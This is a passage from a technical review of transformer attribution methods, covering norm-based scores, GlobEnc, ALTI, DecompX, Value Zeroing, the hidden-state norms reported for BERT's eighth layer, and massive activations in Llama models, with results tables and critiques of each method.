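| When the decoder reads the word | Average | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| | Best | 29.8 | 25.0 |

The error rate of the best layer's norms fell between those of two standard alignment programs, fast_align (28.4) and GIZA++ (21.0). Norms also had a lower error rate than weights in a second model with eight heads per layer, where the best layer for norms scored 26.3 and the best layer for weights scored 38.7.

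Picking the best layer normally requires a reference alignment. But the layer with the largest average weighted norm also had an error rate of 25.0 for words input to the decoder, so norms could identify a good layer without one. For words the decoder was about to output, the same rule picked a layer with an error rate of 83.0, and Kobayashi and colleagues left the reason for future work.

Norms helped mostly because of the end-of-sentence token, which often had the highest weight but a short vector, much like SEP in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues counted a link to this token as "no alignment", whereas earlier studies had probably excluded it. Excluding it might have narrowed the gap between weights alone and weights multiplied by norms, since the highest weight would then have fallen on a real word. Because the experiment scores each method against a reference alignment, it tests whether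 the links are plausible, not how much each token contributes.

### Adding the residual connection and layer normalisation

BERT adds the output of attention to the block's input (the residual connection), then normalises the sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended the method to both steps in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*.

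The residual connection is easy to include, because it adds $x_i$ to token $i$'s own term. Normalisation looks harder, since it divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the terms at once. But that standard deviation is a single number, $s(y)$, for the whole sum $y$. Each term $y_j$ can be divided by it separately:

$$\text{LN}(y) = \sum_j g_y(y_j) + \beta, \qquad g_y(y_j) = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

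Here $m(y_j)$ is the mean of the term's entries. The terms and the shift $\beta$ add up exactly to the block's output.

The paper used these terms to calculate a mixing ratio. This is the norm of everything a token receives from other tokens, divided by the sum of that norm and the norm of what the token keeps from itself. In the table, the average ratio on the Wikipedia passages falls as the calculation covers more of the block. The third row follows an earlier convention that assumes the residual connection supplies half of the output.

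| Included in the calculation | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and norms | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, with half assigned to the residual connection | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights, norms and residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Weights, norms, residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

By this measure, each attention block mostly preserves the token it started with. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest this is why other researchers could remove or overwrite many of BERT's attention patterns with little harm. The blocks preserve the token partly because the transformation $f$ shrinks its input in large models, to 0.88 times its length in BERT-base. In BERT-tiny, $f$ stretches the input to 1.86 times its length, and the mixing ratio is 37 per cent.

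The mixing ratio also depended on the token. In the middle and later layers of BERT-base, it was 19 to 30 per cent for masked tokens, which BERT has to predict from context, compared with 15 to 20 per cent overall. Common words had higher ratios than rare ones, meaning that BERT kept less of the original word (the rank correlation between frequency rank and mixing ratio was −0.54). *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* proposes that BERT encodes a word's importance in this ratio because normalisation prevents it from using the hidden state's norm. The pattern was stronger in BERT-large but absent or reversed in four smaller versions of BERT, so it isn't a general property of the architecture.

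A low ratio in each layer can still add up to a lot of mixing overall. If each of 12 layers kept 81 per cent of a token's own vector, only about 8 per cent would remain after all 12. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) also objected to the ratio because the vector that a later layer "preserves" already contains context from earlier layers. Measuring how much an input word affects the final output requires combining the layers.

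### GlobEnc: combining the layers

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, combined norm-based scores with rollout, a technique other researchers had developed for attention weights. Rollout treats each layer's scores as shares and multiplies them along every path from an input token to the output.

Suppose a model has two layers. In the first, CLS takes 0.9 of its content from itself and 0.1 from *good*, while *good* takes 0.6 from itself and 0.4 from *not*. In the second, CLS takes 0.7 from itself and 0.3 from *good*. The share of *not* in the final CLS vector is then 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The share of *good* is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25, and the remaining 0.63 comes from CLS.

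GlobEnc also covers more of each layer. Modarressi and colleagues included the residual connection and normalisation around BERT's feed-forward block, but left out the block's own output because the block is nonlinear, so its output doesn't split neatly into one term per token.

They tested each version by its rank correlation with gradient × input, on BERT models fine-tuned for three tasks. HateXplain is a hate-speech dataset.

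| Included in the score | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights and norms | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Also the residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Also the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Also the second normalisation (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Adding norms and the residual connection greatly improved the agreement, but also adding the first normalisation, as the 2021 method does, eliminated it. Modarressi and colleagues found that the learned gains of both normalisation steps contain a few extreme values, which tend to be opposite in the two steps. They suspect that the second step partly undoes the first. A method that describes half a layer exactly can therefore score worse than one that describes the whole layer less precisely.

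Gradient × input is a weak standard, however, because it also tends to give long vectors higher scores. In later removal tests on SST-2, GlobEnc did worse than gradient × input, even though the two methods' scores agreed closely.

### ALTI: allowing for direction

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà ran those removal tests in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022). They argued that norms are misleading because they leave out the direction of each token's term. The hidden states of BERT-type models tend to point in similar directions, but the terms summed to produce them point in much more varied directions, especially in the early layers, so some terms partly cancel each other.

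Suppose the output of an attention block is the sum of three terms:

| Token | Term | Norm | L1 length of the output without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | 5 | 6 |
| B | (−4, 0) | 4 | 7 |
| C | (0, 2) | 2 | 1 |

The output is (1, 2), which has an L1 length of 3. A and B have the largest norms but nearly cancel, and most of the output comes from C.

Ferrando and colleagues' method, ALTI, measures how close each term is to the output. With $T_j$ for the term of token $j$, the score is

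$$c_j = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|y - T_j\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|y - T_k\|_1\big)}$$

The numerator is how much subtracting the term shortens the output. Subtracting C shortens the output from 3 to 1. Subtracting A or B lengthens it, so both score zero and C gets the whole share. ALTI measures the change in the output's length, not the distance the output moves. That distance always equals the length of $T_j$, so a score based on it would be the norm again.

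The norm is still the right measure of the effect of removing one term from one sum. Removing only A would change the output from (1, 2) to (−4, 2), a larger change than removing either of the others, yet ALTI gives A no credit. But norms can't be added up to measure the effect of removing several terms at once. Removing A and B together changes the output only to (0, 2). Most removal tests delete several tokens together, which may favour ALTI.

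ALTI uses the L1 norm to limit the influence of a few unusually large entries in BERT's vectors. Like GlobEnc, it then combines the layers by rollout. The table shows how much BERT's predicted probability falls on average when up to half of the tokens are removed, starting with the highest-ranked. IMDB's film reviews are much longer than the sentences in SST-2. In the last task, BERT decides whether a hidden verb is singular or plural.

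| Score | SST-2 | IMDB | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights with rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Norms from the 2021 method with rollout | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.273 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI with L2 instead of L1 | 0.300 | 0.286 | 0.374 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

Comparing the second and fifth rows is the fairest test of the objection, because both use the same terms, L2 norm and rollout, and differ only in whether they measure a term's length or its closeness to the output. Measuring closeness more than doubled the score on SST-2 and nearly doubled it on IMDB. Switching from L2 to L1 made much less difference. Adding the second normalisation to ALTI had a negligible effect, so leaving it out seems to harm scores based on length far more than scores based on closeness.

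### DecompX: following the vectors to the label

Rollout and ALTI both reduce each token's contribution vector to a single number after every layer, so the vector's direction is lost. If the next layer ignores that direction, both methods still pass the token's share on.

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) therefore keeps the vectors. It splits every hidden state into one vector per input token and carries these vectors through all the layers without merging them. At the end, it passes the parts of the CLS vector through the classifier's output head. This gives each token a positive or negative score for each label, and a label's scores add up to its logit.

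This required a way to split the feed-forward block. For each entry, DecompX replaces the block's non-linear function with a straight line through zero that gives the correct output for the actual input. The parts then add up exactly, but the division of credit is only a convention. Suppose an entry has the value −1, the sum of 3 from one token and −4 from another. BERT's function turns −1 into about −0.16, so the slope is about 0.16 and the tokens' shares are about 0.48 and −0.63. Without the second token, the function would return about 3. The second token therefore lowered the output by about 3 by suppressing the first, but its share under DecompX is only −0.63.

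Even so, DecompX did much better than the earlier methods in removal tests on BERT. The scores are AOPC values, with masks replacing the removed tokens. Abbasi and colleagues later obtained somewhat different scores for DecompX in their own tests.

| Score | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
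| Integrated Gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX without the feed-forward blocks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX with norms instead of label scores | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

The version of DecompX in the fifth row still follows the vectors through every layer, but it ranks tokens by the length of their part of the final CLS vector. On SST-2 its score is less than half that of full DecompX, and lower than GlobEnc's. A norm can't distinguish a word that supports the predicted label from one that opposes it. In a negative review, the word *charming* may have a long vector that pushes towards "positive", and masking it would make the model more confident that the review is negative.

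The loss was smaller on the other three tasks, and on MNLI the version with norms still beat ALTI and Integrated Gradients. Modarressi and colleagues also ran the reverse test on SST-2, keeping only the 10 per cent of tokens that DecompX ranked highest. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points from 92.9, compared with 7.3 points for the next-best decomposition method and 15.6 for the best gradient method.

### Value Zeroing: removing one value vector

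Value Zeroing, a method from Mohebbi and colleagues, avoids the problem of splitting a layer into terms. It sets one token's value vectors to zero in one layer, runs the rest of that layer as usual, and uses cosine distance to measure how much the other tokens' output vectors change direction. The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights don't change, as they would if the token were deleted. The comparison uses the whole layer's output, so it includes the effect of the feed-forward block.

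Value Zeroing was tested on the BLiMP agreement sentences that Abbasi and colleagues later used for NormXLogit. Attention weights were worse than random scores at identifying the words that determine the correct form. Weighted norms from the 2020 method did much better, and Value Zeroing did best. The 2021 method suggested that BERT hardly used these words, although BERT chose the correct form 96 per cent of the time.

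To measure how much each input token contributed, Mohebbi and colleagues blanked out one token at a time and recorded how far the probability of the correct word fell. They compared these drops with each method's scores after rollout.

| Score | Rank correlation, pretrained BERT | Rank correlation, fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Weighted norms (2020) | 0.19 | 0.14 |
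| With residual connection and normalisation (2021) | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The original weighted norms did better here than the 2021 method and GlobEnc, and about as well as ALTI, so covering more of the layer doesn't guarantee a better score. All the correlations are low, including Value Zeroing's.

Modarressi and colleagues criticised this test because it removes only one token at a time, which makes redundant words look unimportant. When they masked many tokens at once in RoBERTa, Value Zeroing with rollout performed poorly on SST-2 and MNLI. They acknowledge that this may be partly because they used fine-tuned classifiers, whereas Mohebbi and colleagues had the model fill in a missing word. Value Zeroing also depends on rollout to combine layers, so it loses information between layers, as ALTI does. It may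 be better suited to questions about a single layer. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024), for example, used it to trace which context words shape a target word's vector at each layer.

Value Zeroing is also slow. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes it as computationally heavy because it needs many passes through the model. For a text of 512 tokens and a model with 12 layers, it recomputes a layer 6,144 times, about as much work as 512 full passes. Weighted norms need one pass and some extra multiplication.

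Value Zeroing and the decomposition methods also treat the attention weights as fixed. If *not* matters because it changes which words a later token attends to, none of these scores measures that effect.

### Decompositions for text generators

Llama and Qwen models normalise before each block, unlike BERT, so they need different formulas. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) worked out the terms for ALTI and the 2021 method. Leaving out any constants, the term that token $j$ contributes to the attention block's output at position $i$ has the form

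$$T_i(x_j) = \sum_h \alpha^h_{ij}\Big(\frac{x_j}{\text{RMS}(x_j)} \odot \gamma\Big)W^{V,h}W^{O,h} \;+\; [i=j]\,x_i$$

where $h$ runs over the heads and $[i=j]$ is 1 for the token's own term and 0 otherwise. The first part uses normalised vectors, but the residual $x_i$ keeps its full length. In a model whose hidden states grow from layer to layer, the token's own term may therefore dominate any comparison of norms.

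Other recent work measures each term's effect on a particular prediction. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) adapts ALTI-Logit to the Llama family. This successor to ALTI splits the predicted token's logit into contributions that add up to it. Like DecompX, *DePass* (2025) divides hidden states into components and carries them through a language model's layers.

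*TPA* (2025) divides up a probability instead, to detect false statements in answers that a model bases on retrieved documents. It estimates the probability of the next token from the hidden state before and after each block, and uses the difference as the block's score. If the estimate for *Paris* rises from 0.10 to 0.35 across an attention block, that block's score is 0.25. The block scores, together with separate scores for the input embedding and the last normalisation step, add up to the final probability. Unlike a norm, a score can be negative.

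Researchers still use norms where a rough ranking of tokens is enough. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) shortens prompts for large language models by using GlobEnc and DecompX to find the influential tokens. It computes the scores on a BERT-type encoder trained for the task, so they measure each token's influence on that encoder, which may differ from its influence on the model that receives the prompt.

*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) applies the 2020 idea of Kobayashi and colleagues to whole attention heads, scoring each head by the average L2 norm of its output over a text. It measures the vectors before the output matrix, whereas they measured them after it, so a head could score highly even if that matrix then shrinks its output. The paper tests separately whether a head has a causal effect, by setting the head's output to zero.

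## Hidden-state norms in BERT's eighth layer and in a translation model

Weighted norms and the methods that followed them split a layer's output into one part per token. Measuring the length of a token's hidden state is much simpler, because the model already computes that vector. Ghosh, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation*, propose this as a way to explain BERT. They define a token's activation strength as the L2 norm of its hidden state after the eighth of BERT-base's 12 layers, and report that content words, such as nouns and adjectives, score highest.

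They chose layer 8 because they regard it as the point where BERT moves from syntax to meaning. They computed the norm of every token in 732 sentences and proposed a threshold at the 75th percentile of a sentence's norms. In their account, the tokens above the threshold (the HIGH group) carry most of the meaning, while the rest (the LOW group) mainly hold the sentence together.

### How far apart the words are

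The main example is the sentence *Who is the prime minister of Canada?* Ghosh and colleagues give its layer-8 norms twice, once in an analysis of that layer alone and once in a comparison with layer 9.

| Token | Layer 8, analysed alone | Layer 8, in the comparison | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 19.66 | 18.87 | 17.31 |
| who | 21.00 | 19.80 | 19.43 |
| is | 20.81 | 19.78 | 18.72 |
| the | 20.36 | 19.93 | 19.10 |
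| prime | 21.98 | 20.42 | 18.47 |
| minister | 21.41 | 20.36 | 19.08 |
| of | 21.38 | 20.89 | 18.65 |
| Canada | 21.40 | 21.40 | 19.99 |
| ? | 10.91 | 19.85 | 19.99 |
| SEP | 9.59 | 9.57 | 7.61 |

In the single-layer analysis, they rank *prime* first, *minister* second and *Canada* third, and don't rank the function words. If they had ranked every word, *of* would have come fourth, 0.02 behind *Canada* and 0.04 behind *minister*. The longest of the seven word vectors is only 8 per cent longer than the shortest.

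The comparison with layer 9 gives different layer-8 norms for every token except *Canada*, and gives *of* a larger norm than both *prime* and *minister*. Ghosh and colleagues ran BERT in evaluation mode, which involves no randomness, so the same sentence should always produce the same norms. They don't explain the discrepancy.

The question mark's norm is even less consistent. It is 10.91 in one column, 19.85 in the other, and 21.05 in a similar sentence, *Who is the president of France?* The 10.91 may be a copying error, since it is also the norm of SEP in the France sentence. In that sentence the question mark ranks second, between *president* (21.08) and *France* (20.99). Ghosh and colleagues explain this by calling it the pivotal element of the inquiry, but elsewhere they report that punctuation generally has lower norms. Under their percentile rule, the question mark in the France sentence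 would fall in the HIGH group and *France* in the LOW group.

Ghosh and colleagues list example tokens for the whole corpus rather than averages for each word class. The top-ranked tokens include *fold* from *unfolds*, *no* from *connoisseur* and *ant* from *nonchalant*. The tokenizer produced these fragments by splitting rarer words, so their high norms could reflect rarity or splitting as easily as meaning.

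### The 76 per cent figure

Ghosh and colleagues also claim that HIGH tokens account for most of the change when a sentence is edited. They measure a token's activation shift, which is the distance between its hidden states in two versions of a sentence:

$$\Delta_i = \|h_{A,i} - h_{B,i}\|_2$$

Ghosh and colleagues measured this for *Enjoying a beautiful day at the park!* and *Enjoying a beautiful walk at the beach!* The two replaced words moved furthest, by 17.8 and 15.8, and together made up 46 per cent of the total. Among the unchanged words, *at* (8.9) and *the* (8.0) moved further than *beautiful* (7.1), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that function words contribute little. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the movement of the unchanged words to BERT re-encoding them to fit the new context.

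The claim that HIGH tokens contribute 76 per cent of the shift comes from another sentence, *Who is the president of Canada?* Its shifts are hypothetical numbers introduced with the word "Suppose": 11.2 for *president*, 9.7 for *Canada* and 6.6 for the other four words together. The 76 per cent therefore illustrates the formula and is not a finding. The two HIGH tokens also make up a third of the sentence's six words, whereas Ghosh and colleagues put the share of HIGH tokens at about a quarter.

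Even a real figure of this kind would be weak evidence about norms. If a token's hidden state has length 21 in both versions, a shift of 17.8 comes entirely from the vector turning by about 50 degrees, and a norm doesn't measure direction. Ghosh and colleagues did not test whether removing tokens changed BERT's output, or compare their ranking with gradients, attention weights or human judgments.

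### Why BERT's norms are so similar

BERT normalises at the end of every layer, which rescales each hidden state to a norm of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is its number of entries, just before the point where Ghosh and colleagues measured it. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) gives a short proof. Subtracting the mean leaves a vector whose norm is $\sqrt{d}$ times the standard deviation of its entries, and the next step divides by that standard deviation. In BERT-base, $d$ is 768, so every token has a norm of $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7, at this point.

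The learned gain $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ come next. If $z$ is the normalised vector, the norm that Ghosh and colleagues measured is

$$\|h\| = \sqrt{\sum_k (\gamma_k z_k + \beta_k)^2}, \qquad \text{where } \sum_k z_k^2 = 768$$

If all the gains were equal and the shift were zero, every token would still have the same norm. With unequal gains, a token's norm depends on which dimensions (positions in the vector) hold its large entries. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) describes the possible outputs as lying in an ellipsoid, mostly near its surface. The ellipsoid is a sphere that the gains have stretched in some directions and squashed in others.

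Consider a model with four dimensions, gains of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, and no shift:

| Token | Before normalisation | Norm | After normalisation | Norm | After the gain | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (30, −30, 30, −30) | 60 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | (0.80, −0.80, 0.80, −0.30) | 1.42 |
| B | (−1, −1, −1, 3) | 3.5 | (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73) | 2 | (−0.46, −0.46, −0.46, 0.52) | 0.95 |
| C | (2, −1, −1, 0) | 2.4 | (1.63, −0.82, −0.82, 0) | 2 | (1.31, −0.65, −0.65, 0) | 1.60 |

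A starts out about 24 times as long as C but ends up shorter. B has the lowest final norm because most of it lies in the fourth dimension, where the gain is small.

BERT's real gains have a similar pattern. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) lists them for each layer. In layer 8 they average 0.81, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. Multiplying 27.7 by this average gives 22.4, slightly above the norms of ordinary words. Dimension 308 has the largest gain, 1.16, and dimension 381 has the smallest, 0.34.

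Dimension 381 may explain why SEP's norm is less than half that of a word. A vector lying almost entirely in that dimension would have a norm of about 9.3 in layer 8 and 7.3 in layer 9, where the gain is lower. SEP's measured norms are 9.6 and 7.6. The dimension could also produce the differences in norm between words. If the gain in all other dimensions were 0.81, a token with 5 per cent of its squared length in dimension 381 would have a norm of 22.0, like *prime*, and one with 21 per cent would have a norm of 20.4, like *the*. This rough calculation ignores the shift, and nobody has checked it against the hidden states.

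Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Suppression*, found the most extreme values in these dimensions at SEP, CLS, punctuation and very common words such as *the*, *and* and *of*. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found that the size of a token's entry in dimension 381 correlates with how often the token occurred in BERT's training data, most strongly in layers 4 to 6. If the vectors for common words have more of their length in a dimension with a low gain, their norms will be slightly lower regardless of what the words contribute to the sentence.

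A dimension with a low gain can still be important. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled dimensions 308 and 381 in the final normalisation step of every layer, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell by 28 points from 84. Disabling a random pair of other dimensions had almost no effect. A token whose hidden state lies mostly in dimension 381 has a short vector because of the low gain, even though that dimension strongly affects the model's accuracy.

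### Norms taken before normalisation: a translation model

One way around this problem is to measure the vector before the normalisation step. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Importance-Aware Data Augmentation for Document-Level Neural Machine Translation* to train a better translation model. Their model translates one sentence at a time, with up to three earlier sentences as context, which such models tend to underuse.

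To address this, they replace important words in the current sentence of the training text, so that the model has to recover the meaning from the context. They also replace unimportant words in the context, so that the useful ones stand out. In their example, the context is *Because of paralysis, my grandmother's legs have stopped working*, and the current sentence is *Today, she had another attack*. The method would tend to replace *she* and *attack* in the current sentence, and *because* and *have* in the context.

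They tried two measures of importance. TNORM is the norm of the top layer's feed-forward output, before layer normalisation. They justify it by citing Schakel and Wilson's word2vec results, although those concern static vectors from a much simpler network. GNORM is the norm of the gradient of the training loss with respect to the token's input embedding. Unlike TNORM for a source word, it depends on the correct translation. It takes more compute than TNORM because each training step needs an extra backward pass as well as an extra forward pass.

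Wu and colleagues convert either norm into a replacement probability. They subtract the document's average, divide by its standard deviation and multiply by 0.1 to get a score $\psi$. The probability is then

$$p = \sigma\big(\sigma^{-1}(0.1) \pm \psi\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

with a plus sign in the current sentence and a minus sign in the context. A token whose norm is two standard deviations above average has an 11.9 per cent chance of replacement in the current sentence and 8.3 per cent in the context, compared with 10 per cent for an average token. So the norm only slightly changes which words the method replaces.

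The table gives BLEU scores for English–German translation on three collections of text. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training method | TED talks | News | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 24.3 | 24.4 | 31.2 |
| Replacement at random | 24.6 | 24.9 | 31.9 |
| Replacement guided by TNORM | 26.1 | 26.3 | 32.8 |
| Replacement guided by GNORM | 26.2 | 26.4 | 33.0 |

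Both measures beat random replacement on all three collections, and GNORM was ahead of TNORM by only 0.1 or 0.2. The gap was wider on a test where the model chooses between the German pronouns *er*, *es* and *sie*, a choice that often requires context. Accuracy was 73.8 per cent with GNORM, 71.2 with TNORM and 68.0 with random replacement.

Some of this improvement could come from other parts of the method, since Wu and colleagues also changed the training objective to make the model's predictions for the original and damaged texts agree. They therefore ran the full method on the TED talks with random scores in place of the norms. They also tried the other three ways of combining the plus and minus signs, including the reverse of their design. COMET, in the last column, is a neural network's estimate of translation quality.

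| Scores used (TED talks) | BLEU by sentence | BLEU by document | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.6 | 28.4 | 25.4 |
| TNORM, as designed | 26.1 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| TNORM, other three combinations | 25.5–25.7 | 28.3–28.9 | 28.9–29.5 |
| TNORM without rescaling | 24.5 | 27.8 | 25.0 |

The norms clearly add something that random scores do not. But if a long vector marked an important word in the sense that Wu and colleagues intend, reversing the design should do worse than random scores, because it would hide the useful context and leave the current sentence easy to translate. Instead, every combination beat random scores by a wide margin on sentence-level BLEU and COMET. Document-level BLEU was the only metric on which most of the gain depended on the direction. The GNORM results were similar, with sentence-level scores of 25.7 to 25.9 for the other combinations. Much of the benefit may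 therefore come from replacing some kinds of word more often than others, regardless of which kinds.

Wu and colleagues report that, compared with random replacement, GNORM replaced more words from the major classes in the current sentence and fewer in the context. They say this confirms that the method identifies important words. They didn't do this analysis for TNORM, so their study doesn't show whether the hidden states with the largest norms in a translation model belong to nouns, function words or punctuation.

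### Extreme values as clues to the text

A norm combines all the entries of a vector, but the few largest entries alone may carry information. An experiment posted on an online forum tested this on six small language models, three GPT-2 and three Pythia. The data were sentences that another language model wrote on ten subjects, such as computer science or American football, and with twelve attributes, such as being in Japanese or in capital letters.

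For each combination of subject and attribute, the experimenter estimated how often activations of each size occurred in each layer, ignoring which dimension or token they came from. The experimenter then matched each new sentence to the most likely combination, and repeated the process using only the extreme values, often a few dozen out of many hundreds per layer.

Using only the extremes failed almost completely in the two smallest Pythia models. In the other four, it slightly raised the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1), by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for attributes. Japanese was very easy to recognise, and Spanish and capital letters were fairly easy. Subjects were much harder, with many scores between 0.2 and 0.35.

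These results show that the size of extreme activations is related to the kind of input text. They don't measure token importance, because the method labels whole sentences and doesn't score individual tokens. It also doesn't test whether the model uses the extreme values, which could predict the kind of text without affecting the model's output.

Wei and colleagues clipped extreme values in a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on QNLI. Inside the feed-forward blocks, they reduced all activations between 10 and 100 to 10, which affected about 3 per cent of tokens and left accuracy at 91.0 per cent. When they lowered the limit enough to cut many smaller outliers as well, accuracy dropped to 85.9 per cent, so the very largest values mattered least to this model's accuracy.

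### Checks for a claim about hidden-state norms

Supporting a claim like that of Ghosh and colleagues would require comparing content and function words that are equally common. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira cite an earlier study in which BERT's vectors were shorter for more frequent words, so word frequency alone could produce a gap between the two classes. Puccetti and colleagues also found evidence that frequency helps cause the unusual dimensions. They trained small BERT models from scratch, one of them on text in which they had replaced many common words with rare ones. Disabling the worst dimension lowered that model's accuracy on MNLI by 2 points, compared with 13 and 32 points for the models trained on ordinary text. The altered text also made the model somewhat worse overall, which may account for part of the difference.

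Position needs a similar control. In the comparison with layer 9, the layer-8 norms of the seven words in the Canada sentence rise almost steadily from left to right, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between norm and position. One sentence is weak evidence, but English questions often put function words first and names last, so the effects of position and word class are easy to confuse. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) linked some of the extreme dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa to position. When they trained a RoBERTa model without position embeddings, the extreme dimensions disappeared, but the model was also very poor at predicting words.

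The ranking should also hold in more than one layer. In the Canada sentence, *prime* has the longest vector of the seven words in layer 8 but the shortest in layer 9, where the question mark has the longest vector of all the tokens by a small margin. Measuring before normalisation would let lengths vary more, but massive activations, which often occur at the first token or at punctuation, could then distort the norm.

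Only a removal test can show a token's contribution, and the test must remove the same thing the norm measures. Deleting *of* from the input tests the word, whereas a layer-8 norm measures a vector that already contains information from much of the sentence. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) averaged the hidden states of either the content words or the function words in each document, then trained a simple classifier to identify the document's topic from the average. In early layers the function words were far less informative than the content words, but in later layers they were nearly as informative. Blanking out the hidden state at *of* could therefore do much more damage than deleting the word. Mudarisov and colleagues include the hidden-state norm in a pruning test of this more direct kind.

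*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) shows how such checks can undermine an appealing explanation. The paper trained a small gate to decide, for each token, whether a simpler linear block could replace a feed-forward block in GPT-2 Medium. The gate's decisions seemed to separate function words from content words, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.62 depending on the layer. The paper then measured how much the replacement worsened the model's output at 50,000 tokens, and tried to predict this effect from 13 features, including frequency, part of speech and position. In the reported layers, these features explained 0.2 to 1.3 per cent of the variation, and the effect's correlation with being a function word was 0.05 or less.

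## The largest hidden-state norms: first tokens and punctuation

Llama, Qwen and most other current text generators, unlike BERT, don't normalise the hidden state itself as layers add to it, so its norm can grow without limit. At a few tokens, the hidden state becomes more than a hundred times as long as at neighbouring tokens. Each of these tokens is usually a full stop, a line break or the first token in the text.

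### Massive activations in Llama 2 7B

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) traced these large norms to a few entries in the hidden-state vectors. They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. In Llama 2 7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations per layer, of which at most four are massive. In one example, their magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2.

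In this model, massive activations occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32. In Llama 2 13B and GPT-2, they occur only at the first token. In Mixtral 8x7B, they also occur at words such as *and* and *of*, and reach a magnitude of 7,100.

If the two largest values in the Llama 2 7B example belong to the same token, that token has a norm of about 3,044. An ordinary token whose entries have a median magnitude of 0.2 has a norm of about 19 if its 4,096 entries follow a bell curve centered at zero. Under these assumptions, the largest norm is about 160 times the ordinary one.

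### Setting the values to zero or to their average

To find out what massive activations do, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. They then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

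| Intervention | Llama 2 7B: perplexity | Accuracy | Llama 2 13B: perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero had no effect. The averages in the last row came from 100 other texts, so the models need these values to be large but don't need them to reflect the current text. The largest massive activation in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 across the 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, constants that a network adds regardless of its input.

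Two other findings support this conclusion. In Llama 2 7B, attention to these tokens adds nearly the same vector at every position. Sun, Chen and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each head, which gave it an explicit bias. This model performed as well as the standard one and developed no massive activations.

The weights that produce the values are just as critical. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) identified the five rows of an early feed-forward block's input matrices that respond most strongly to a start-of-text token. In Llama 3 8B, these rows make up about 0.0005 per cent of all weights. Setting them to zero raised average perplexity on three text datasets from 8 to 123, while zeroing all the other rows in the same two matrices raised it only to 21.

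### From an early feed-forward block to an attention sink

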